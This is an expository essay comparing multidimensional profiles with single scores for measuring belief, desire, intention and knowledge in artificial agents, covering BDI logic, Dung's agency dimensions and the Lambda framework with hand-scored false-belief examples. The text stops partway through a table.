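# Profiles or single scores: measuring belief, desire, intention and knowledge in artificial agents

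## What is a profile of cognitive states?

A profile of cognitive states is a list of separate numbers for the different kinds of state an artificial agent may have, such as belief, desire, intention and knowledge. A single score, or scalar measure, instead gives the whole agent one number for how much of a mind, how much agency or how much intelligence it has. An artificial agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts in pursuit of some goal. People tend to describe such systems in the words they use for one another, saying that a chess program knows an exchange would lose a rook, or that a travel assistant wants to finish a booking. Researchers who try to turn these descriptions into measurements can use either a profile or a single score.

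Cognitive states are states such as believing or wanting, which we identify by their role in reasoning and action. The term implies nothing about conscious experience. Most cognitive states are also propositional attitudes, meaning that they concern a proposition, which can be expressed by a that-clause. For example, Galileo believed that the earth moves, and a farmer hopes that it will rain. Two people can take different attitudes to the same proposition, and one person can take a single attitude, such as belief, to thousands of propositions.

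### Belief, desire, intention and knowledge

To believe something is to take it to be true. A woman who reaches for her coffee without looking up believes the mug is on the desk, whether or not the thought crosses her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an ordinary adult believes a vast number of things but can have only a few in mind at once.

To desire something is to want it to be so. Desires differ in strength and often conflict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of a person who wants to lose weight but wants ice cream more, and will probably eat it.

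To intend something is to have settled on doing it. Many people would like to see Cairo, but someone who has decided to go next spring and turns down work for those weeks intends to go. Philosophers disagree about whether intention is a distinct kind of state. Some treat it as a sort of desire, some as a belief about what one will do, and some as a mixture. Intention differs from desire in at least one way that matters for software. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, require an agent's intentions, but not its desires, to be consistent with one another. A person can want to spend all of Saturday at the sea and also want to spend it all in bed, but cannot sensibly intend both.

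Knowledge requires truth. A traveller who reads an outdated timetable may believe that her train leaves at nine when it leaves at 8:50. Her belief is false, so it isn't knowledge. On the traditional account, knowledge is belief that meets further conditions, chiefly truth and justification. The philosopher Timothy Williamson instead treats it as a basic state in its own right. On either account, finding out whether the traveller knows when her train leaves requires checking the departure time as well as examining her.

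Philosophers often sort attitudes by their direction of fit. If I believe that it is raining and the sky is clear, my belief is wrong and I should change it. If I want rain and the sky is clear, I have made no mistake, and the weather would have to change to fit my desire. Belief therefore has a mind-to-world direction of fit, and desire a world-to-mind one. As *A State of Besire* (2021) summarises Michael Smith's causal version of the idea, a belief that *p* tends to disappear when a person perceives that *p* is false, while a desire that *p* tends to persist. This version could almost be used as an experimental protocol. Other philosophers prefer a normative reading, on which the difference lies in what each kind of reasoning ought to aim at.

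Direction of fit groups intention with desire and knowledge with belief. On John Searle's view, as Kissine (2007) sets it out, an unfulfilled intention, like an unfulfilled desire, is a case of the world failing to fit the mind. Truth distinguishes knowledge from belief, and commitment distinguishes intention from desire. These four attitudes don't cover every cognitive state. Imagining that a banana is a telephone resembles belief more than desire, but someone imagining this isn't trying to represent the banana accurately.

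### Where the list comes from

Three of the four states come from the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. The model draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in the 1980s that people are planners and that intentions play a role in their practical reasoning that beliefs and desires together cannot. Rao and Georgeff (1991) turned much of Bratman's theory into a formal logic in which intention has equal standing with belief and desire. Their later paper, *BDI Agents* (1995), connects the logic to working software and gives an engineering argument for having all three.

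Rao and Georgeff use air traffic control to explain why a system needs beliefs, desires and intentions. Wind shifts unpredictably, and the system gets only spot readings of it from some aircraft at some times. No single reading reveals the whole situation, so the system needs beliefs, a stored record that it can update. It also has desires, which are objectives that may not all be achievable together, such as landing one aircraft at 19:00, landing another at 19:01, and getting the most out of the runway. Under classical decision theory, the system would pick the best course of action and pick again whenever something changes. But picking takes time, and the wind may change again during the calculation. Carrying out the first plan regardless is no better, since that plan may no longer make sense. Rao and Georgeff's solution is to store the chosen course of action as an intention and reconsider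 it only under stated conditions.

They tested this in OASIS, a system then running trials on live radar data at Sydney airport. Its sequencing agent kept to a landing order until it believed all the aircraft had landed, or no longer believed the next one could make its slot. A change in the wind alone did not make it reconsider the order.

The logic starts from a decision tree, which has choice nodes (what the system might do), chance nodes (what the environment might do) and payoffs at the ends. Rao and Georgeff eliminate the chance nodes by splitting the tree into many trees, called possible worlds, one for each way the environment could turn out. The probabilities across worlds represent belief, the payoffs on paths through them represent desire, and the paths selected by some rule of deliberation represent intention. Next they drop the numbers, so in the resulting logic an agent either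 believes a proposition or does not, and the same holds for desire and intention.

Rao and Georgeff's axioms for belief (the system that logicians call KD45) forbid contradictory beliefs and give the agent correct beliefs about what it believes. They do not include the axiom that whatever the agent believes is true:

$$B\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

Adding the axiom that whatever an agent believes is true yields a standard logic of knowledge. Rao and Georgeff leave it out on purpose, because sensors can be inaccurate and a system's beliefs need only represent the likely state of its environment. A BDI agent can therefore satisfy every axiom about belief, desire and intention and still have false beliefs about its environment, which is the case for including knowledge in a profile as a fourth component.

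The model therefore lists components but provides no scale for them. Anyone who wants to score them must first decide what it means to have a belief, and there are two main views on that.

### Two views of what there is to measure

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a way of predicting a system's behaviour that he calls the intentional stance. Someone using it treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. They then predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. Dennett argues that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively this way is a believer in the full sense, and that there is nothing more to being a believer.

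An obvious objection to Dennett's intentional stance is that it makes everything a believer, since even a lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that wants to stay where it is. Dennett replies that the stance adds nothing in the lectern's case, because we already knew what the lectern would do. With people, animals and chess computers, it gives predictions that we have no other practical way of getting. A harder objection, which he credits to Robert Nozick, is that if Martian physicists could predict human bodies particle by particle, we would be believers only in the eyes of less clever observers. Dennett answers that the Martians would miss a real pattern, which exists whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions. For example, a stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many different movements of finger and throat, and the market will respond in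 the same way to all of them.

The other camp takes attitudes to be internal representations. According to Jerry Fodor, its most influential member, Galileo believes that the earth moves if his brain contains a representation that means the earth moves and that functions as a belief in his mental computations. If the representation functions as a desire instead, he wants the earth to move.

These views support different measurements. On Dennett's view, the evidence is how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it than by using some simpler description, and over how wide a range of situations. On Fodor's view, the evidence is inside the system, so we have to find the state, establish what it represents, alter it, and see whether the system's reasoning and actions change to match. Dispositionalists, who identify a belief with a bundle of tendencies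 to act (and, on more liberal versions, to infer and to feel), mostly agree with Dennett that the evidence is in behaviour.

Behavioural evidence can mislead when it comes from a narrow range of situations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a sycophant who always acts as though she thinks the president good and wise, but believes the opposite. Looking inside an agent carries a different risk, because there may be no tidy belief-like parts to find. Dennett insists that finding a pattern in behaviour and finding a matching pattern in the machinery are separate empirical claims. He thinks human brains will probably turn out to have some version of the matching pattern, but that doubting this is no reason to doubt the pattern in behaviour. A good behavioural score can therefore stand even if a search for belief-like parts fails, but it does not prove that such parts exist.

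Sometimes both methods give the same answer. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) discusses language agents, programs that surround a language model with files recording observations, goals and plans. Its main example is a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023, where one agent's initial description included the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like. Attributing the goal to the agent connects conversations that would otherwise seem to have little in common, so the intentional stance does well. An English sentence in the agent's memory also states the goal and helps to cause the behaviour, so Fodor's conditions seem to hold too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have beliefs and desires on a wide range of theories, with the main exceptions being those that require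 conscious feeling or a human-like internal organisation. This case is unusually easy, though, because the designers wrote the goal in plain language and put it in a file. With a bare neural network, which has no such file, an investigator could get a clear result from one method and nothing from the other.

### What the numbers in a profile stand for

A component of a profile is an item that receives its own score. A four-part attitude profile, for example, is a list $(b, d, i, k)$ with one entry each for belief, desire, intention and knowledge. A component can have several facets, or ways it can vary. Beliefs can vary in accuracy, coherence, stability and depth of nesting. "Jay will be at the party" is a plain belief, while "Sally thinks that Jay wants to avoid her" contains one attitude inside another. The Λ (Lambda) measure of Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu is a profile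 with a separate number for each kind of attitude and each kind of complexity.

A number labelled "belief" is still ambiguous, because it could measure how many beliefs the system has or how complex they are. For the sake of argument, Dennett allows a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold and that the boiler is on. He also doubts that anyone could devise an agreed method of counting beliefs. If a woman believes that her mug is on the desk, for example, it is unclear whether she has a further belief that it is not on the floor, and another that it is not on the roof.

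The number might instead measure how good the beliefs are, for instance how many of them are true. The result would then depend heavily on which beliefs the tester samples. Dennett asks us to suppose that Democritus's physics was entirely false. Democritus would still have had countless true everyday beliefs, about which house he lived in and what to look for in a pair of sandals. He would get nearly full marks on a test of those beliefs but score zero on a physics test.

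A profile might instead report how far the system counts as a believer. Dennett sees a long continuum between thermostats and human beings. A simple thermostat connected to a different sensor could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that its states are about temperature. As it gains eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it could work in fewer other settings, until it becomes fair to say that it has beliefs about heat and about the room it is in. Eric Schwitzgebel, a dispositionalist, also allows for borderline believers, which have some but not all of the tendencies that make up a typical belief.

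These readings can give very different results for one system. A thermostat with a good sensor has hardly any beliefs, is nearly always right, and barely qualifies as a believer. Democritus had a great many beliefs, was very bad at physics (on Dennett's supposition), and was as much a believer as anyone. The other components are ambiguous in the same way. A score of "desire: 0.8" could mean that a system has many goals, that its goals are well ordered, or that it has a strong claim to having goals at all. None of these readings measures confidence in a particular proposition. If someone is 90% sure it will rain, we know her degree of belief about the weather but almost nothing about her as a believer.

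Attitude profiles also differ from ability profiles, which score what a system can do, such as reason, remember or plan. An agent can be good at planning, which is an ability, without having any particular plan, such as to leave on Tuesday, which is an attitude. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make this distinction when they discuss language models. They treat performance on mock job interviews for software engineers as evidence of reasoning ability and use other evidence for beliefs and desires. Knowledge is harder to classify. Knowing that Goldbach's conjecture remains unproven is an attitude to a proposition, but according to Gilbert Ryle, knowing how to construct a truth table is an ability. Jason Stanley and Williamson argue that know-how is also knowledge of propositions. A profile that scores knowledge has to specify which sort it covers, because otherwise a high score could reflect either.

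Particular attitudes come and go, but the capacity to form beliefs of a certain kind, such as beliefs about what other agents want, usually lasts much longer. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) provides a formal vocabulary in which every mental state has a start and an end, so that a user can ask which beliefs an agent held at a given moment. A count of those beliefs describes only that moment. Suppose someone deletes the party from the memory file of the agent in Park's town. The agent loses that desire but could acquire another like it tomorrow. If someone instead leaves the file alone and replaces the language model with a much weaker one, the goal is still on record, but the agent may no longer be able to plan a party.

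## Why might a single number misdescribe an agent?

Suppose a tester gives the party-planning agent in Park's simulated town a single score of 80, and a week later the score has dropped to 60. The cause could be a deleted goal or a weaker language model, and an engineer couldn't tell which from the score alone. A profile would help because a deleted goal would lower the score for desire, while a weaker model would lower the score for planning.

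The general argument for profiles has three premises:

1. The components can vary independently, so two agents can have the same total and very different components.
2. No way of weighting the components into a total is privileged over the others.
3. To explain or predict what an agent does, we often need to know which of its components are high.

If all three are true, a single number leaves out information we need, and an arbitrary choice of weights can decide which of two agents scores higher.

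### From levels of consciousness to dimensions

The argument first took shape in research on consciousness, but the reasoning carries over to scores for belief and desire.

Doctors who treat brain injuries have long placed patients on a scale of levels of consciousness, from coma to conscious wakefulness. In *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016), Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued that no single scale can order these states, because they differ in several respects, some to do with what a person is conscious of and others with what the person can do with it. Evers, Farisco and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminaries to artificial consciousness*, note that a patient in a vegetative state is awake but not aware, while a dreamer is aware but not awake. Which of the two ranks higher depends on whether we go by wakefulness or awareness. Bayne and Carter (2018), in *Dimensions of consciousness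 and the psychedelic state*, think it wrong to call the state produced by psychedelic drugs "higher", because the drugs affect different aspects of consciousness in very different ways.

Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, extended the argument from patients to species. In their view, it barely makes sense to ask whether a human is more conscious than an octopus. They ask instead how finely an animal perceives, how finely it weighs good against bad, how far its experience forms a single perspective, how far it connects one moment with others, and how far it distinguishes itself from the world. Species are hard to rank even on perception alone, since elephants probably have much richer experiences of smell than we do and less detailed ones of sight.

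Some of the experiments that Birch and colleagues review bear on one dimension at a time. In one, rats had to enter a cold chamber to reach a sugar solution. They tolerated lower temperatures for sweeter solutions, which suggests that they were weighing the sugar against the cold. In another, pigeons learned a task with one eye and then tried it with the other. They could transfer what they had learned if the stimulus appeared in the lower front part of the visual field, but almost none could if it appeared higher up or to the side. Birch and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had not yet compared how sophisticated different species' evaluations are, so they were proposing a form for profiles before anyone had the data to complete them.

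### Dung's five dimensions of agency

*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2024) applies the same approach to artificial systems, placing each at a point in a five-dimensional space.

| Dimension | Minimal level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Keeps seeking certain states in many situations, so that ascribing goals helps us predict it (bacteria, chess engines) | Works out the expected value of each action from its likely outcomes and picks the best |
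| Autonomy | Starts its own behaviour (animals, video-game agents) | Also learns enough to acquire behaviour and goals that its designer did not give it (cats) |
| Efficacy | Acts on its surroundings, but only virtual ones or under human supervision (video-game agents) | Achieves its goals in the physical world without help or monitoring (animals, some possible robots) |
| Planning | Has learned that some outcomes are worth reaching for what they lead to (scrub jays, systems that learn from rewards) | Makes coherent plans over long periods |
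| Intentionality | No separate threshold, though having beliefs is part of the way there | Acts for reasons that it can reflect on, endorse or revise (humans, perhaps some other animals) |

The idea of minimal goal-directedness comes from Dennett's intentional stance. A pocket calculator lacks it because saying that the calculator wants to get its sums right doesn't help predict or explain what it does. To test for the higher level, psychologists train an animal to press a lever for food and then make the food unappealing, for example by pairing it with illness. If the animal stops pressing, it was acting on the value of the food, but if it keeps pressing, it has only learned that pressing is good.

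Intentionality is the most demanding dimension. Dung requires beliefs that are separate from the system's motives, can combine with different motives, and change in response to evidence. He also requires the system to be able to consider its reasons as reasons. He thinks these abilities together are enough for acting for reasons, but leaves open whether there is another way to do it. He assumes that conscious experience is not necessary, though he admits this is controversial.

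Dung treats goal-directedness as basic. A robot that picks its movements at random might move without prompting and knock things over, but he does not count this as autonomy or efficacy because the robot has no goals. The other four dimensions are conceptually independent of one another. People with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, score high on everything except efficacy.

The question "which has more agency?" may have no answer. If one system plans better and another acts more effectively, Dung thinks there need be no further fact about which is more of an agent. One system does have more agency if its profile is at least as high as the other's on every dimension and higher on at least one. A system without minimal goal-directedness is not an agent.

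Dung claims six virtues for this account. It allows for agents that did not evolve, and for agents that are not made of biological material. It gives agency an explanatory role that concepts such as intelligence and sentience don't already fill, and it stays close to established usage. It gives definite verdicts that researchers can test, and it is informative. A one-dimensional scale could also have the first five virtues, so the case for a profile depends on informativeness. But the rivals Dung discusses under that heading mostly just classify things as agents or non-agents, and a scale from 0 to 100 would also be more informative than those. He argues much more briefly against a single graded scale, saying that the concept of agency serves too many purposes for any one dimension to cover.

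Dung's dimensions of agency also differ from a profile of belief, desire, intention and knowledge. Goal-directedness is close to desire, and intentionality requires belief, but efficacy is not an attitude and knowledge is not a separate dimension. On his account, a system could therefore gain agency without any change in what it believes or wants.

### Profiles of agents for governance and of awareness

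Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, keep autonomy and efficacy but replace Dung's other three dimensions with goal complexity and generality. They use the resulting "agentic profiles" to identify the governance problems raised by different kinds of system, from narrow assistants to highly autonomous general-purpose agents. Their dimensions probably differ from Dung's because their purpose does. A regulator often doesn't need to know whether a system reflects on its reasons, but does need to know how many kinds of task it can take on, which none of Dung's five dimensions directly measures.

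In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) propose profiles of awareness, meaning a system's abilities to process, store and use information in pursuit of a goal. The profiles imply nothing about consciousness. Their five provisional dimensions are spatial awareness, temporal awareness, self-awareness (chiefly of the system's own physical state), metacognitive awareness (monitoring its own processing) and agentive awareness (recognising and adjusting what it can do in its surroundings).

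Meertens and colleagues set four requirements for any evaluation of awareness. It must suit the domain a system works in, since a swarm of delivery robots and a language model face demands too different for one fixed set of tests to measure both well. It must have several dimensions. It must work at any scale, because tests on individual drones can miss what the whole swarm can do. And it must predict performance on tasks while scoring more general abilities, so that one lucky success doesn't count as an ability. A single score could meet all of these requirements except the need for several dimensions, which Meertens and colleagues support largely by citing research on consciousness and the specialisation of most artificial systems. Their framework therefore relies on the argument for profiles more than it adds to it.

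### Do the components vary independently?

Dung claims that autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality are conceptually independent, but they could still be correlated in actual agents. Height and weight are separate concepts too, yet tall people tend to be heavy, so a single number for body size would describe most people fairly well.

Among living things, the different dimensions of agency may well be correlated. Dung finds at least minimal forms of goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy throughout the living world, and he expects higher degrees of planning to correlate strongly with general intelligence. Artificial systems are a better place to look for exceptions, because engineers can change one part without changing the rest. A language model that only outputs text has no efficacy on Dung's account. If someone connects it to software that sends emails and moves money, its efficacy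 rises, even though the model itself is unchanged.

Crook argues in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* that systems built on deep learning separate features of agency that used to occur together. He describes agency along eight dimensions, and his main example is a neural network that recommends videos on a site like YouTube. He rates it high on goal-directedness and on structural coherence (how well its parts work together), low to moderate on autonomy, and very low on embodiment and on reflecting on its own goals. He bases these ratings on reasoning, not tests. He calls his chart comparing the network with a bacterium, a human and an industrial robot purely illustrative.

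Other striking contrasts in this literature are also hypothetical. In *Multi-Dimensional Assessment for AI Cognition (MAAC)*, Doleh and Chinnam (2026) describe two models that both score 84% on MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects. Model A scores 91 for using tools and 38 for avoiding false statements, while Model B scores 74 and 81 on the same measures. The example, which they label as hypothetical, illustrates what a dissociation would look like but is not evidence that any two real models differ in this way. Meertens and colleagues also draw hypothetical awareness profiles for a robot swarm, an agricultural gripper and a network that classifies medical images.

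Doleh and Chinnam specify what would count against their framework. Its nine scores would add no information if they rose and fell exactly with benchmark accuracy, but Doleh and Chinnam predict correlations below 0.70 for most of them. At 0.70, accuracy would account for about half of the variation in a dimension, so a profile could still add substantial information. Only test results from real systems can show whether the prediction holds. If one factor explained nearly all the variation in those results, that would undermine the claim that the dimensions are independent for the systems tested.

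### Who chooses the weights?

The MAAC example is more useful as an illustration of weighting. Model A's nine scores average 63, and Model B's average 75. A single number can therefore distinguish the two models if it is the average of the nine scores rather than accuracy on MMLU.

But the average depends on the weights. Model A scores higher than Model B on using tools, on processing efficiency, and on what Doleh and Chinnam call cognitive load (how well performance holds up as demands increase). Suppose a company that needs fast automated work gives each of these triple weight. Model A now averages 72 and Model B 70, which changes their order even though the models are the same.

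Even with equal weights, a single score depends on how someone has drawn up the list of dimensions. If they split one dimension into two and keep the weights equal, they double its influence relative to the others. Dung also gives no common unit for his levels, and he does not say how much planning would make up for a lack of efficacy.

A purpose does seem able to justify a set of weights, and Dung's own discussion of ethics supports this. He thinks autonomy, efficacy and planning matter to the danger that an AI system might seek power, while the relevance of intentionality is unclear. But intentionality may be the most important dimension when the question is whether a system matters morally for its own sake, since a system that reflects on its interests and endorses them might thereby come to care about them. A safety team and an ethics committee could each have a well-justified single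 score, and the two scores could rank the same systems in opposite orders. The premise about weights should therefore be restricted to the claim that no weighting is privileged for every purpose. Someone with one settled purpose and a good reason for the weights can accept that claim and still use a single score.

### Does it matter which component is high?

Crook thinks a recommender system is risky because of both its low scores and its high ones. We recognise agents partly by their bodies and by the way they start moving on their own. A recommender has no body in this sense and acts only when a user prompts it, so people don't treat it with the caution they would show an opponent. But it pursues a goal, adapts to each user and learns, so it is good at keeping them watching. A single score somewhere in the middle would hide this combination of low and high scores.

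He gives four conditions for a whole profile to help explain a harm. First, the user must suffer harm by acting against her own considered goals while using the system. Second, the system must behave as though it were maximising something that depends on her doing so. Third, the harm would have been absent or less severe without the system's agential properties. Fourth, it would have been absent or less severe if the user had recognised the system as an agent. Without the fourth condition, the system's strengths alone could explain the harm.

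Crook cites findings that recommender systems increase excessive viewing, which supports a role for the strengths. His only evidence for the role of recognition comes from studies in which people responded differently to a system depending on how researchers described it, and he calls this evidence only suggestive. So the example shows how an explanation could depend on a profile, but it doesn't establish that compulsive viewing has this explanation.

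Meertens and colleagues report a clearer result from an experiment by Lee and others on a swarm of robots handling boxes. The robots knew either a box's exact location or only its quadrant, and could either diagnose their own faults or only detect them. The swarm with the most information of both kinds was not the most efficient. Any total that rises whenever a component rises would have ranked that swarm first, and so would have failed to predict the most efficient one. Reading the components separately wouldn't be enough either, because efficiency depended on how they combined. The experimenters supplied the abilities and tested them in one scenario, so the result doesn't establish how often totals mislead.

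A single score is sometimes enough. A warehouse manager choosing between two swarms for one job can run both and buy the faster one. Profiles become useful when the job changes or something breaks, but even then only testing can show whether they predict performance better than a single score.

### When to stop dividing

Five numbers can lose information too, because one dimension may combine different abilities. Dung's autonomy dimension covers both starting one's own behaviour and learning, but Crook rates the recommender fairly well on learning even though it never acts unprompted. Researchers have already begun to add dimensions. *All animals are conscious in their own way* describes a later framework by Dung and Albert Newen with ten dimensions of consciousness, where Birch and colleagues had five. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* notes that perceptual richness can itself be divided by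 sense, since people who lose their sight through damage to the retina or visual cortex can still hear, smell and feel pain. Dimensions could be divided further until the profile was as long as a complete description of the animal.

This is not a serious problem for profiles, because all measurement loses information and the argument for profiles concerns only information that somebody needs. That argument suggests dividing a component only when some of the systems being compared are high on one part and low on another, and when knowing which part is high would change an explanation, a prediction or a decision.

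The first half of the rule comes from Birch and colleagues, who divide the richness of vision into how much an animal sees at once, how small a difference it can notice, and how well it sorts what it sees into categories. A species that is better in all three respects has richer visual experience overall. If the three correlate poorly across species, Birch and colleagues suggest comparing species on each one separately. The second half of the rule resembles a test that Meertens and colleagues apply to dimensions, which must be useful for explanation as well as gradable and conceptually distinct.

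The cost of leaving a component whole depends on how closely its parts correlate. Take $k$ parts, rescale them so that they vary equally, and suppose that every pair has the same correlation $r$. Their average then accounts for this share of the total variation:

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

If the correlation between each pair of four parts, $r$, is 0.8, their average captures 85% of the variation, but if $r$ is 0.2, it captures only 40%. Even a high correlation doesn't always justify combining the parts into one score. Almost everyone who is awake is also aware, but patients in a vegetative state are awake without being aware, and their doctors need to know about both. Correlations that held among older AI systems may also not hold for new kinds.

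Under the same rule, we may have to merge components, and we would have to use a single number if all of them rose and fell together. Anyone who uses the rule to answer the regress objection has to accept that possibility. The rule doesn't fix the number of facets of belief in advance. A thermostat's beliefs can be accurate but are never about what anyone else believes, which is a reason to score accuracy and nesting depth separately when comparing thermostats with agents that have beliefs about others' beliefs.

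## How does the Λ framework score each kind of cognitive state?

Nesting depth is one of four properties that the Λ framework scores for each kind of attitude. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, AI researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, invented the framework in the summer of 2017, soon after Bringsjord had argued with the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch about how to measure consciousness. They introduced it in a short workshop draft, *Introducing Λ for Measuring Cognitive Consciousness* (2018). By cognitive consciousness they mean an agent's knowing, believing, intending, desiring, perceiving, fearing and so on, considered only as structure and computation. This definition excludes feelings, so Λ is a profile of attitudes, although it is described as a measure of consciousness.

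### Writing attitudes as formulas

To apply Λ, someone first has to write an agent's attitudes as formulas in a cognitive calculus, which is a logic with special operators for attitudes. Ordinary logic can express that a marble is in a box. A cognitive calculus can also express that an agent $a$ believes this at time 3:

$$\mathbf{B}(a, 3, In(marble, box, 3))$$

The operators **K** (knowledge), **I** (intention), **D** (desire) and **O** (obligation) work in the same way, and one operator can appear inside another.

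Attitudes need their own operators because they break a rule of ordinary logic, which is that we can swap two names for the same thing without changing what is true. If the caretaker is the thief, whatever is true of the caretaker is true of the thief. But a headmistress can believe that the caretaker is honest without believing that the thief is honest. Logicians call contexts that allow the swap extensional, and those that don't intensional (with an s). Bringsjord and colleagues (2018) warn in *Tentacular Artificial Intelligence, and the Architecture Thereof, Introduced* that planning software can go wrong if it represents beliefs in a purely extensional language.

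The calculus they mostly use sorts things into types, such as agents, times, events and actions. It includes an existing logic of how events change the world and rules for drawing conclusions from formulas that contain attitude operators. Govindarajulu has written a theorem prover, ShadowProver, and a planner, Spectra, that can reason with such formulas.

### The four indices

Λ is a function that takes an attitude operator and an index, and returns a natural number:

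$$\Lambda : M \times \mathbb{N} \to \mathbb{N}, \qquad M = \{\mathbf{B}, \mathbf{K}, \mathbf{I}, \mathbf{D}, \mathbf{O}, \ldots\}$$

The index selects the property to score. For example, $\Lambda[\mathbf{B}, 0]$ is a score for the nesting of beliefs, and $\Lambda[\mathbf{D}, 3]$ is a score for the time span of desires.

| Index | Name in the draft | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Intensional complexity | How many attitudes are nested inside one another |
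| 1 | Quantificational complexity | How often "every" and "some" alternate |
| 2 | Extensional complexity | The depth of the part of the formula that contains no attitudes |
| 3 | Time complexity | The largest gap between times mentioned in the formula |

Each score is a maximum, so if an agent has a thousand plain beliefs and one belief about someone else's belief, that one belief determines the score for nesting. The scores describe an agent at a moment or over an interval, though Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also use them to discuss the highest level that an agent or a species could reach.

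Index 1 uses a standard classification from logic, based on the quantifiers $\forall$ ("for every") and $\exists$ ("for some"). To classify a sentence, we move all its quantifiers to the front, group adjacent ones of the same kind into blocks, and count the blocks. A sentence with no quantifiers has level 0. "Some box is empty" is $\Sigma_1$ because it has one block and starts with "some", while "every box is empty" is $\Pi_1$. "Every lock has a key that opens it" has the form $\forall x\,\exists y$, so it is $\Pi_2$, and "one key opens every lock" is $\Sigma_2$. The Greek letter shows which quantifier comes first, but Λ uses only the number of blocks.

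Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's own example is the definition of a limit in calculus. A function $f(x)$ has the limit $L$ as $x$ approaches $c$ if:

$$\forall \varepsilon > 0 \;\; \exists \delta > 0 \;\; \forall x \; (0 < |x - c| < \delta \rightarrow |f(x) - L| < \varepsilon)$$

The definition has three alternating blocks and starts with "every", so it is $\Pi_3$. If an agent knows that another agent knows this definition, and nothing else is going on in its mind, then $\Lambda[\mathbf{K}, 1] = 3$.

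### A false-belief test, scored by hand

Psychologists use the false-belief test to find out whether a child understands that other people can be wrong. Sally puts a marble in a basket (time 1) and goes out. Anne moves the marble to a box (time 2). Sally comes back (time 3), and the tester asks the child where Sally will look for the marble (time 4). The right answer is the basket, but children under four or five usually get it wrong.

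Suppose that Pia, who is six, passes the test. Just before she answers, her attitudes include these:

| Formula | In words |
|---|---|
| $\mathbf{K}(p, 3, In(marble, box, 3))$ | Pia knows that the marble is in the box. |
| $\mathbf{B}(p, 3, \mathbf{B}(s, 3, Put(s, marble, basket, 1)))$ | Pia believes that Sally believes she put the marble in the basket. |
| $\mathbf{B}(p, 3, \mathbf{B}(s, 3, \forall x\,(Put(s, marble, x, 1) \rightarrow In(marble, x, 3))))$ | Pia believes that Sally believes the marble is still in whatever she put it in. |
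| $\mathbf{B}(p, 3, Look(s, basket, 4))$ | Pia believes that Sally will look in the basket. |
| $\mathbf{I}(p, 3, Say(p, basket, 3))$ | Pia intends to say "the basket". |

Finn, who is three, fails. He hasn't considered what Sally believes, and expects her to look where the marble is:

| Formula | In words |
|---|---|
| $\mathbf{K}(f, 3, In(marble, box, 3))$ | Finn knows that the marble is in the box. |
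| $\mathbf{B}(f, 3, Look(s, box, 4))$ | Finn believes that Sally will look in the box. |
| $\mathbf{I}(f, 3, Say(f, box, 3))$ | Finn intends to say "the box". |

The draft doesn't define every index exactly, so we score the children using a counting convention that fits its examples. Each formula counts towards the row of its outermost attitude. For nesting, we count every attitude operator, including the outermost, so a plain belief scores 1. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu count the same way when they say we have a third-order belief if we believe that you believe that we believe that Palo Alto is in California. For quantifiers, we look inside nested attitudes, as they do with the limit. They leave extensional depth undefined, so we count how many ordinary predicates and functions are nested inside one another. For time, we subtract the earliest numbered time inside the outermost attitude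 from the latest. An attitude with no formulas scores 0.

Pia's table is:

| Pia | Nesting (0) | Quantifiers (1) | Extensional depth (2) | Time span (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Knowledge | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Intention | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Desire | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Finn's table is:

| Finn | Nesting (0) | Quantifiers (1) | Extensional depth (2) | Time span (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
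| Belief | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Intention | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Desire | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros for desire mean only that neither list includes a desire of the child's own. Adding up the entries would give Pia 10 and Finn 6, but the totals wouldn't show that the difference comes entirely from their beliefs. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also explain failure on the test by a difference in beliefs, since they hold that passing requires beliefs about another agent's beliefs, with at least basic quantification in what that agent believes. Bringsjord and Konstantine Arkoudas had earlier used one of the first cognitive calculi to build an artificial agent that passes the test.

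### Scoring a moral decision

The worked example in the draft is an agent applying the doctrine of double effect, a principle for dilemmas in which every option has good and bad consequences. *Strength Factors* (2017), another paper on cognitive calculi, notes that both experts and untrained people use it. Roughly, the doctrine permits a harmful action if the action isn't wrong in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the harm isn't the means to that effect, and the good outweighs the harm. To apply it, an agent needs beliefs about consequences, an understanding of its obligations, and its own intentions.

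Bringsjord and Govindarajulu report these values for one moment of the agent's reasoning:

| Attitude | Index 1 | Index 2 | Index 3 | Index 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 2 | 1 | 1 | ∞ |
| Knowledge | 1 | | | |
| Obligation | 1 | | | |
| Intention | 1 | 1 | | |

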